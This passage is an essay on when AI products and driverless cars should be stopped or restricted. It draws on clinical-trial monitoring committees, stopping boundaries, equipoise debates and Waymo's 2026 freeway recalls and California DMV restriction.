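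The FDA warns that too strict a definition of independence could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have often worked with a sponsor in their field. CTTI would allow minor past connections if members disclose them.

### Would a committee work for a chatbot?

The charter would be the easiest part to transfer. It could fix the definition of an incident, the baseline, the measure of exposure, the deadline for reviewing cases and the conditions for restarting the count. A developer can use any of these to postpone a stop. The FDA notes that some committees oversee a drug's whole development program instead of a single trial. A chatbot committee could similarly follow every version, so that the record would carry over from one release to the next.

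The committee should receive the raw data as well as the developer's summary: every conversation the classifier flagged, the reviewers' decision on each, and the total number of conversations. A million conversations a day produce about 1,000 flags, so members could not read every flagged conversation, but they could check a sample.

Suppose the chatbot is causing incidents at the feared rate, and the developer's reviewers wrongly reject one real incident a day. If the committee rechecks 100 randomly chosen rejections a day, which takes about eight hours, it has a 10% chance of finding that day's mistake. It would need 22 days to have a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. Starting with the rejections that the classifier scored as most serious would probably be faster.

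Closed sessions need more adaptation because the committee cannot keep incidents secret from the developer's engineers, who have to read them to fix the problems. But it can keep the people who classify incidents from knowing which version each came from or how close the count is to the boundary. Then they have no reason to start looking for incidents to exclude when the count reaches 9.

A trial committee's usual pace would be far too slow for a chatbot. If the committee met every three months, a version with the feared incident rate could cause about 360 serious incidents between meetings, 180 more than the developer had accepted. The FDA recognizes a similar problem in short trials, where a committee may be impractical. It suggests pausing before each dose increase so that the committee can review the data, or appointing an independent monitor who can act faster. A chatbot developer could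 do both, pausing before each stage of a release and keeping one outside monitor on call the rest of the time.

That monitor would need access to private conversations, some of them about suicide or abuse. To protect users' privacy, the monitor could work inside the developer's systems, with names removed and a log of every conversation opened. The monitor would also need specialists who could judge a case within hours, such as a psychiatrist for a self-harm case or a security expert for a hacking case. It may be hard to find enough specialists with no financial ties to the developer or its competitors.

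The biggest gap is that a chatbot developer lacks a reason to obey its monitoring committee. A drug company that ignores its committee may later need the FDA to approve the drug, and the agency can ask for the committee's records. A chatbot developer generally needs no such approval. It could give the committee power by contract, for example by agreeing that the release freezes automatically when incidents cross the stopping boundary and that only the committee can lift the freeze. A weaker alternative would be to publish every recommendation it rejects.

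### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo and a regulator each ordered a stop to the company's freeway driving in 2026. Waymo had offered driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the first incidents. In six events on April 11 and 19, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars responded to closures.

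On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. SFist (2026) reported that the company had suspended freeway service in multiple cities by May 22.

A second internal body, the Safety Board, asked for more information on June 1 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and could fix them with a software update, which it began installing on June 16. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25, but not yet in the Bay Area. On July 30, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would be back on freeways there within days.

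The problem returned in the fall, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to recall documents that Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes, so the last three incidents came after the update.

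But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says three cars entered a construction zone on November 5, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). If both dates refer to the same event, it is unclear whether the cars already had the update.

On November 6, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

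On November 11, the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for testing and one for commercial service (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It found that the company's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets.

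Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day, although the order applied only in California. It told Newsweek that it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter writes that the agency wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable. On November 19, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a fix as of November 30.

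### Acting on a pattern instead of an injury rate

The DMV argued that Waymo's dangerous behavior had continued after attempts to correct it, not that its injury rate was too high. It told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May incidents.

NHTSA is examining a similar failure. It has opened a query into whether a Waymo software update prevented the company's cars from driving past stopped school buses. Most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo reported that the update was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

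A rule based on injuries would have been much slower. If one closed-lane entry in 20 injured somebody, there would still be a 57% chance of no injuries in the 11 entries that Waymo reported for October and November, so the absence of injuries is weak evidence that the entries were safe. Waiting for enough injuries to trigger a stop would have meant more risk to road workers, who had no say in whether the cars drove there, because cars would have had to hit some of them first.

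The cars in a driverless fleet also run the same software, so one fault can affect many of them at once. Seven cars entered construction lanes on the same day in May. When a human driver makes this mistake, other drivers are no more likely to make it.

One reasonable objection is that the DMV's public statements did not include the number of freeway miles driven or closures encountered, so outsiders could not tell whether Waymo's cars entered closed lanes more often than human drivers do. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Another objection is that a regulator that acts without a threshold may respond to whichever failure attracts the most attention, and the Interstate 280 video had gone viral.

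The restriction could also do harm if passengers switch to human-driven cars and those cars are more dangerous. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes does not establish that they are, because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

The order seems justified. The behavior was clearly dangerous and had continued after more than one attempt to fix it, and the restriction left most of the service running. The condition for return is harder to defend, because it requires "effective corrective actions" without giving Waymo or the public a standard for judging whether they are effective.

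The DMV could require Waymo's cars to handle 300 closures in a row correctly with a specialist behind the wheel. If they passed, the agency could be 95% confident that the cars would enter fewer than 1% of closures. A system that entered only one closure in 1,000 would have a 74% chance of passing. The closures would need to vary in layout, since 300 passes of the same cones would prove little.

### Comparing who decides

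A developer can assign the decision to order a stop to its own safety team, a committee of its board of directors, or an outside committee it appoints. A regulator can also make the decision.

| Who decides | Speed | Information | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Hours to a day | Everything the developer has | Low, since managers control its budget and can overrule it |
| Board committee | Days to weeks | Whatever staff and executives provide | Moderate, since it can overrule managers but has duties to the company |
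| Outside committee | Days, or hours with a monitor on call | Whatever its charter guarantees | Higher, though the developer appoints and pays its members |
| Regulator | Days to months | Mandatory reports, complaints and anything it has the power to demand | Highest, though it may face political pressure |

Waymo's internal committee acted fastest, restricting freeway driving the day after the May 18 incidents. The Safety Board took three weeks to decide on a recall. The DMV imposed its restriction within a week of the early November incidents, but almost six months after those in May.

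The company's weakness was deciding when to restart. It returned to freeways after its fixes in April and June, and both times the cars entered closed lanes again. A sensible division of authority would let an internal team stop a product without asking anyone, but require an outside committee or regulator to agree before it restarts after a serious or repeated failure. The internal team has the information needed for a quick stop, and a restart can usually wait for an independent review.

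Board committees can also have the authority to order a stop. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the conditions included a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. But its members depend on the company's staff to tell them about incidents, so they would benefit from seeing the same raw incident counts as an outside committee.

### Legal powers to order a stop

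The California DMV had held the power to impose partial restrictions for only about six months when it used that power against Waymo. Until April 28, 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It used those powers sparingly. In August 2023, after Cruise's driverless cars had blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire truck, the DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet.

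In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. After claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging, the DMV took away the company's driverless permit and never gave it back.

The DMV can now limit how many cars a company operates, the areas and types of road they use, and the hours and weather they drive in. It can also require a human driver in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it corrected the problem. The new rules also require companies to report their total miles in testing and commercial service, so the agency should be able to calculate incident rates. Police officers can report violations through formal notices, which gives the DMV a source of incidents that the company does not select.

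Other authorities have different powers. The table summarizes the main ones from the laws themselves.

| Authority | What it can do | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Order a recall of vehicles or equipment | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk |
| FDA | Order a company to stop distributing a medical device, and then to recall it | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
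| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Seek an order restricting or banning a practice | Deception, or substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |
| National market surveillance authorities in the EU | Require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, usually together with a breach of the AI Act |
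| European Commission | Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and fine it for refusing | That the measure is necessary and appropriate, for example because of a serious systemic risk |
| Data protection authorities in the EU | Ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently | A breach of data protection law |

None of these laws sets an incident rate at which the authority must act. Most allow it to act on a risk before anyone is hurt, as the DMV did. An authority could use a crossed stopping boundary as evidence, but it would still have to show that the legal test was met.

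The AI Act's powers and Article 73's reporting duty both appear to apply from August 2, 2026. But national authorities have fewer breaches to cite until the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

In the United States, a general-purpose chatbot needs no permit like Waymo's, so the FTC is probably the most relevant federal agency. It has restricted an AI product before, in a 2023 settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid's system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties for violations, but gives no power to withdraw a model.

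Italy's data protection authority has already stopped two chatbots. In February 2023, it ordered the maker of the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The next month it issued a similar order to OpenAI over privacy and the lack of age checks in ChatGPT. It then published a list of required changes, and OpenAI restored the service in late April after making enough of them. OpenAI had much clearer conditions for resuming service than the DMV has given Waymo, although specific privacy measures are easier to verify than safe driving around construction zones.

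## When stopping early is right

Anyone with the power to stop a product still needs a good reason to do so. *Societal responsibilities of clinical trial sponsors* (Evans and Pocock, 2001) discusses the main reasons for ending a trial early, and each has a counterpart for an AI product.

| Reason | In a trial | For an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The treatment seems to injure patients | The new version seems to cause more incidents |
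| Benefit | The treatment seems clearly better, so the control group should have it too | The new version seems safer, so the developer ends the comparison and gives it to everyone |
| Futility | The trial is unlikely to find a worthwhile benefit | The new version is unlikely to prove any better than the old one |
| Money | The sponsor no longer expects the trial to pay | The product, or the monitoring, costs more than it earns |

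Stopping a trial early for harm protects the people in it, but less is learned. Stopping early for benefit protects the control group, but the result also guides how later patients are treated, so a mistake affects many more people. Evans and Pocock, like the FDA, ask for less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

When a trial looks futile, the question is whether patients should keep taking risks for little further knowledge. Evans and Pocock accept stopping if the results suggest that any benefit is too small to matter. They are warier of stopping because statistical significance has become unlikely, which is more suited to a sponsor who wants to prove that a drug works than to a scientist who wants to find out whether it does.

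Money is a common reason for stopping a clinical trial early. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* examined 312 discontinued trials in mainland China. Sponsors ended 84 of them (26.9%) for commercial or strategic reasons and 70 (22.4%) for futility or lack of efficacy. Only 11 ended on the advice of a monitoring committee, mostly because of serious safety concerns.

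### Whose uncertainty matters

A doctor who enrolls a patient in a randomized trial leaves the choice of treatment to chance, which seems to conflict with the duty to offer the best treatment available. The usual answer is that randomizing is acceptable under *equipoise*, genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. If the results end that uncertainty, the trial may have to stop.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that people had misunderstood whose uncertainty matters. He called an exact balance of evidence between two treatments *theoretical equipoise*, and almost any new result upsets it. Suppose the chatbot team starts with even odds on whether the new version has 2 or 4 serious incidents per million conversations. A single incident in the first 346,000 conversations would tip the odds toward 4, yet an acceptable chatbot, whose rate is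 2, has about a 50% chance of producing one in that period.

Freedman's alternative, *clinical equipoise*, lasts as long as expert clinicians disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor can have a strong preference and still take part in the trial, provided she recognizes that competent colleagues prefer the other treatment. Freedman thinks investigators can run a trial even if they admit that they would want the new treatment for their own families, because a preference has no special moral weight until the evidence for it would convince their colleagues. Clinical equipoise ends when the people who see the interim results believe that no open-minded clinician who knew those results would still favor the losing treatment.

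A stopping boundary is an advance estimate of when that point will come, and it can be too early or too late. Nine incidents in 2 million conversations might leave specialists divided, while five with the same obvious cause might convince all of them. Freedman asked whether a trial with a strong trend must continue because of other people's "blind fealty to an arbitrary statistical bench mark".

*Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017) is a debate about the concept thirty years after it was introduced. Hey, London and Weijer defended it, partly because it prevents pointless trials. For example, researchers ran 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery, although the estimate of its effect had stabilized after 12.

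Rid and Miller disagreed, arguing that research has a different purpose from medical care and already includes procedures that don't benefit the patient. For example, researchers may thread an extra catheter into a patient's heart only to check whether an artery has narrowed again. If that risk is acceptable for the sake of knowledge, Rid and Miller see no reason to forbid a similar risk from the treatment itself. They would let some trials continue after equipoise has ended, as long as the knowledge is valuable, the researchers have reduced the risks as far as they reasonably can, and nobody faces a risk above a fixed limit.

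This disagreement is about how much the people in a trial may lose for the sake of later patients. *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* (2011) examines three ways to resolve the conflict when early data favor a new treatment, and finds that each only trades one group's welfare against the other's.

The value-of-waiting calculation, which raised the chatbot's first boundary from 9 incidents to 11, involves the same trade-off. It weighs an injury this week the same as one next month, although they may happen to different people. The objection is weaker for a chatbot than for a trial, because many of this week's users will still be using it next month and will benefit from a better decision. But it applies fully to anyone injured in the meantime.

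### Exaggerated estimates

A trial stops early only if its results so far are extreme, and extreme results are usually due partly to luck. Mueller, Montori and colleagues (2007), in *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit*, argue that such trials systematically overestimate benefit, sometimes by a large amount when there have been few events. They consider this an ethical failing as well as a statistical one, because doctors then use the inflated figures to treat patients. They recommend waiting for a large number of events before considering stopping, and then continuing to recruit patients to see whether the trend holds.

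I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* describes a 1999 trial of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, given around the time of surgery. The trial stopped early, after 11 deaths and nine heart attacks, all nine in patients who had not received the drug. The results implied an 80% reduction in mortality, and guidelines then recommended the treatment. A later trial of more than 8,000 patients, which ran to completion, found that beta-blockers reduced heart attacks by 30% but doubled disabling strokes and increased deaths by about 30%. The trials used different drugs and doses, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference. But 11 deaths were far too few to establish an effect on mortality, and the first trial was too small to reveal much about strokes.

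Montori suggests waiting for 200 to 400 events. His colleague Gordon Guyatt would never stop a trial early for benefit. Steven Goodman, a statistician at Johns Hopkins, disagrees. He told I.M. Matters that if a treatment saves lives, it may not matter whether it cuts deaths by 10% or 20%. An early result also has a wide margin of error, and readers can see the uncertainty if the researchers report that margin. In a 2007 article, he found that the average estimate from trials with statistical stopping guidelines differs little from the true effect.

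The chatbot example shows how Goodman and Mueller's group can both be right. Suppose the true rate is 4 per million and the first boundary is 9 incidents.

| | Share of runs | Average estimated rate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first look | 41% | 5.4 |
| Continues to the second look | 59% | 3.5 |
| All runs | 100% | 4.3 |

Across all runs, the estimate is only about 7% too high, as Goodman's argument would suggest, but among the runs that stop at the first look, it is about 34% too high. The public hears mostly about products that have had problems, so the larger error is the one that affects public debate.

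The stop is just as justified despite the exaggeration, because an acceptable chatbot has only a 2.1% chance of reaching the boundary at the first look. But the team should not quote the estimated rate as though it came from an ordinary sample, because any stop at that look produces an estimate of at least 4.5 per million. Even an acceptable chatbot that reached the boundary by bad luck would have an average estimate of 4.8 per million, so the estimate is little help in judging whether the alarm was false.

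The size of the estimate matters more when the team decides what to do next. Suppose all the chatbot's users would switch to a rival with 5 incidents per million if the developer withdrew it. An estimate of 5.4 makes withdrawal look helpful, but if the true rate is 4, withdrawal would increase the number of incidents.

A team can reduce the exaggeration by combining the count with its earlier beliefs. If those beliefs carry the same weight as having seen 2 incidents in 1 million conversations, the average estimate among the stopped runs falls from 5.4 to 4.2. How well the correction works depends on how accurate the beliefs are. Similarly, when Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials to estimate the exaggeration in medicine, in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, they had to assume how common large effects are. They chose 1% for the share of drugs with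 an effect as large as that of the blood thinner warfarin. If such effects are rarer, luck probably accounts for more of an impressive early result.

Developers can make the beta-blocker mistake too. If a new version seems to halve self-harm incidents in a randomized comparison, they face pressure to give it to everyone at once. But the same version might give worse medical advice, which the team would notice only with more data. Keeping a small control group on the old version for longer would help reveal this, though it would leave those users with what looks like the more dangerous chatbot. Continuing the comparison is easier to defend when the apparent benefit is small or rests on a handful of incidents.

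*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, asks researchers to state why a trial stopped early, who made the decision and what part the funder played. It also warns that an unplanned look at the data after very few events has a high risk of catching a random extreme. A developer that announces a stop could give the same details, along with the number of incidents and the planned stopping boundary.

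### Trials that end for commercial reasons

The FAME trial tested whether fluvastatin, a cholesterol drug, reduced heart disease and strokes in elderly people. The sponsor ended it because a similar trial of a competing drug was going to finish first, which made a positive result less commercially valuable. Lièvre and colleagues described the case in the *BMJ* in 2001. *17-Hydroxyprogesterone caproate to prolong pregnancy after preterm rupture of the membranes* quotes their view that enrolling a patient creates "a moral contract" to make the patient's participation useful to the community.

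Evans and Pocock, in a commentary on the case, agree that a sponsor's loss of interest is generally not a good reason to stop, because business needs would then override both the science and the obligation to patients already in the trial. They suggest mitigating circumstances, such as that the competing trial might have answered the question for all drugs of this type, or that the sponsor could have stopped recruiting, followed up the existing patients and combined their results with the other trial's. They also think companies do worse things, such as designing a trial so that it is unlikely to show that their drug is inferior.

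The main argument against these stops is that they can remove the justification for risks participants have already taken. An ethics board approves a trial because the expected knowledge justifies those risks, and a trial that ends too soon doesn't produce that knowledge. Ending a trial for harm is different, because continuing would add risks that the knowledge no longer justifies. The argument is strongest when participants have already taken most of the risk and the main question is still open, and weaker when the trial has barely begun or the answer is already fairly clear.

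Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad (2026), in *Institutional Review Board Obligations Regarding Study Funding Sufficiency*, add two objections. Participants may be worse off than if they had never enrolled, for example because they lose medical supervision or no longer qualify for other trials. They may also have assumed that the study had enough money to finish, which the paper calls the "completion misconception". A general warning on the consent form that the sponsor can stop at any time does little to correct this assumption.

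Roche ended a trial of basmisanil in children with a rare developmental disorder after seven had enrolled. The company said it had made trade-offs "to increase the overall portfolio value". Few children had taken a risk, but their families had presumably hoped for an answer about a disorder that few others were researching.

A harder case arises when the money would do more good elsewhere. *In Global Health Research, Is It Legitimate To Stop Clinical Trials Early* (Lavery, Singer and colleagues, 2009) considers trials of vaginal gels to prevent HIV. Older products were filling the available trial sites while more promising ones were nearly ready for testing. Lavery's group would let an independent body recommend ending a trial to make room, provided a trial of the better product was ready to start and existing participants kept the care they had been promised.

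In the same debate, David Buchanan replied that participants who had used the old gel would never learn whether it had helped or harmed them, and that they would not receive a better treatment in exchange, because nobody would yet know that the new one worked. He also doubted that a committee could compare considerations as different as animal studies, the size of the affected population and the seriousness of the disease.

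AI developers face a similar choice when they move safety staff from an old model to a new one. The old model's users have already borne its risks, and if monitoring stops, nobody may ever learn whether it caused slow harms such as dependence. After supply problems ended the hydroxyprogesterone trial, results from only 12 participants were published because otherwise those women's participation would have been useless. A developer could likewise publish its incident counts and exposure when it retires a model.

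### Can lost revenue count?

It is usually worse for a company to keep a dangerous product on sale to earn money than to end a trial to save money. Ending the trial gives up knowledge that might have justified the participants' risks, but continuing to sell the product adds new risks, and people who have not yet been hurt can still be protected.

The cost rule compares the harm of continuing with a bad version to the harm of stopping a good one, and a developer might want to count its lost revenue in the second. This has some merit, since revenue pays for wages and safety research, and Evans and Pocock acknowledge that the profit motive has helped produce many useful treatments. People also tend to pay for things that benefit them.

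The rule already counts what users lose when a good version is withdrawn, so adding their payments would count much of the same benefit twice. The rest of those payments is largely the company's profit. If including that profit doubled the loss from a needless stop, the chatbot's first boundary would rise from 9 incidents to 10, and the chance of stopping a chatbot with the feared incident rate would fall from 41% to 28%. Users and bystanders would suffer the additional injuries, and the company's owners would receive most of the gain.

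Once the evidence suggests that the rate of serious incidents is higher than the company said it would accept, revenue seems a poor reason to continue. Every business balances safety against cost, and carmakers do not install every conceivable safety device, but an AI developer should strike that balance when it sets the baseline. A developer that accepts 2 serious incidents per million conversations has already decided that a lower rate would cost too much, and outsiders can challenge that decision before anybody is hurt. If stopping threatened to bankrupt the company, the loss to users of its other products would be relevant, but the team can count that loss directly instead of using revenue as a proxy.

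### People who never joined a study

Equipoise justifies exposing people to an uncertain treatment when they have agreed to take part in research and the results will help others. A chatbot's users have usually agreed only to terms of service, and the developer may not share what it learns. Rid and Miller's argument for continuing a trial after equipoise has ended depends on the trial producing socially valuable knowledge, so it gives little support to a company that never publishes its data.

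The users do receive the service, however, and its benefits to them can justify some risk. How much risk depends on what the new version offers them compared with what they would have without it. If the previous version is still available and nearly as useful, moderate evidence of extra harm justifies a rollback, even if specialists do not yet agree that the new version is worse.

Bystanders, such as a road worker in a construction zone or someone a user stalks with a chatbot's help, have neither agreed to the risk nor received the service. A developer can protect them by counting harms to them separately and setting a lower boundary for stopping.

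Suppose a quarter of the chatbot's serious incidents injure bystanders, so the team expects 1 such incident in the first 2 million conversations at the baseline rate and 2 at the feared rate. A boundary of 4 would have a 1.9% chance of a false alarm but only a 14% chance of detecting the feared rate. Lowering it to 3 would raise those figures to 8% and 32%. If the team thinks bystanders deserve more protection than users do, it would accept the extra false alarms, at least for a temporary step such as a freeze.

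Harm can also fall on a small group of users while the overall rate looks safe. In Freedman's account, clinical equipoise in a trial may end for one identifiable group of patients while doctors remain uncertain about the rest. In the earlier example, teenagers had 5% of the conversations and only their incident rate rose, from 2 to 10 per million. After 2 million conversations, the overall boundary of 9 incidents would have only a 5.6% chance of stopping the chatbot. A separate boundary of 2 incidents among teenagers would have a 26% chance, with a similar risk of a false alarm.

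Benefits to the other 95% of users do not compensate the teenagers who are hurt, so a good average does not justify leaving teenagers exposed. If the developer can reliably identify teenagers, it does not need to withdraw the chatbot from adults. The team should decide in advance which groups to test, because 20 separate tests like this one would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm for an acceptable chatbot.

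### The harm that stopping can do

The strongest objections to stopping early concern what people do afterward. The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield caused bowel folding in roughly one infant in 10,000. Its withdrawal in 1999 was easy to defend in the United States, where few children died of rotavirus. But the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Those countries had no replacement until other vaccines arrived in the mid-2000s.

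Withdrawing a chatbot could also leave people worse off. At the feared rate and a million conversations a day, the chatbot causes 4 serious incidents a day. If the developer withdraws it, half of those conversations might move to a less careful rival with 10 incidents per million, while the other half no longer take place. The rival would then cause 5 additional incidents a day, one more than the withdrawal prevented.

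Incident counts also leave out any crises the chatbot prevents. They include a user whom it encouraged to self-harm but not one whom it persuaded to call a friend. If it does prevent some crises, a team that looks only at incidents will underestimate what users lose when the deployment stops. The loss may be greatest for people who struggle to get help elsewhere, such as a disabled person who relies on the chatbot to deal with official letters, or someone on a long waiting list for therapy.

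A sudden stop can itself distress users. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained, some saying they had lost a companion, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. This was a commercial decision, not a safety stop, and complaints do not prove that anybody was injured. The attachment might even have been a sign of the dependence that a safety team should worry about, but people who depend on a chatbot are also likely to suffer if it is suddenly removed.

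Clinical trials can partly reduce the harm of stopping by planning for it. Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad cite a recommendation that every study should have a plan and a budget for an orderly end, so that participants do not abruptly lose both their treatment and their medical care. The developer of a companion chatbot could similarly prepare a message that explains the stop, a way for users to save their conversations, and contact details for human support.

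These objections are much stronger against withdrawal than against a rollback, which gives users little reason to switch to a competitor. They also depend on what the alternative is. A developer will be tempted to assume that every competitor is more dangerous, so it should have to provide evidence for that, preferably before anyone is considering a stop.

Driverless cars provide the best evidence that stopping can do harm. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, replacing its cars with human drivers for a million miles of city trips would cause about three more injury crashes. That is a strong argument against suspending the whole fleet over a fault that appears only on freeways.

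A low injury-crash rate across Waymo's whole fleet does not settle whether its cars should be on freeways. Suppose 10% of the fleet's miles were on freeways, where its cars had 2 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1. With Waymo's published rates for the other 90%, the whole fleet would still have 77% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Ending only the freeway service would keep the benefit in the city and remove the service that did more harm than human driving.

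The effect of such a restriction also depends on how people then travel. Some passengers might switch to human-driven cars, while others might ride in a driverless car along city streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. Judging California's restriction this way would require crash rates for each of those journeys. Without them, the construction-zone incidents do not justify a permanent restriction.

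### Continuing with fewer or better-informed users

A team that is unsure whether to stop can keep the new version running for a small share of its users. This puts fewer people at risk each day, but gathering the same amount of evidence still leads to as many incidents. If the incident rate has doubled, another 2 million conversations will bring 4 additional serious incidents, whether they take two days with all users or 20 days with a tenth of them.

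Limiting the release to a tenth of users gives the team time to gather other kinds of evidence. In five days, those users would have 500,000 conversations, with about 1 additional incident. Meanwhile, reviewers could read all 9 cases that triggered the alarm, look for a common cause and test a fix. If the team is only waiting for the count to rise, a smaller release mostly postpones the same injuries.

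The team could also ask for volunteers. Freedman thought that doctors should tell patients when experts disagree, and should disclose their own preference if it is strong and rests on more than a hunch. A chatbot's developer could explain that the new version had 9 serious incidents instead of the expected 4, that this could still be chance, and that the old version remains available. Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad suggest asking participants to explain back the risk that a study will end early, to check that they have understood it. Asking volunteers a similar question would work better than giving them a box to tick without reading.

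Volunteers solve only part of the problem. They are likely to be more careful and more technically skilled than other users, so a low incident rate among them would not show that the version is safe for everyone. People in a crisis may be the least able to weigh a warning, and some teenagers will claim to be adults. The approach makes most sense when the new version gives volunteers something the old one cannot. A blind user might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk for much better descriptions of images, but hardly anyone would accept it for a more entertaining writing style.

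Users' consent also doesn't protect bystanders. To protect them, a developer has to reduce the risk of each use. In its freeway tests, Waymo does this by having a specialist behind the wheel who can take over if a car heads for a closed lane. A chatbot developer could have a person approve certain replies before they are sent, which is practical for a few thousand conversations a day but not for a million.
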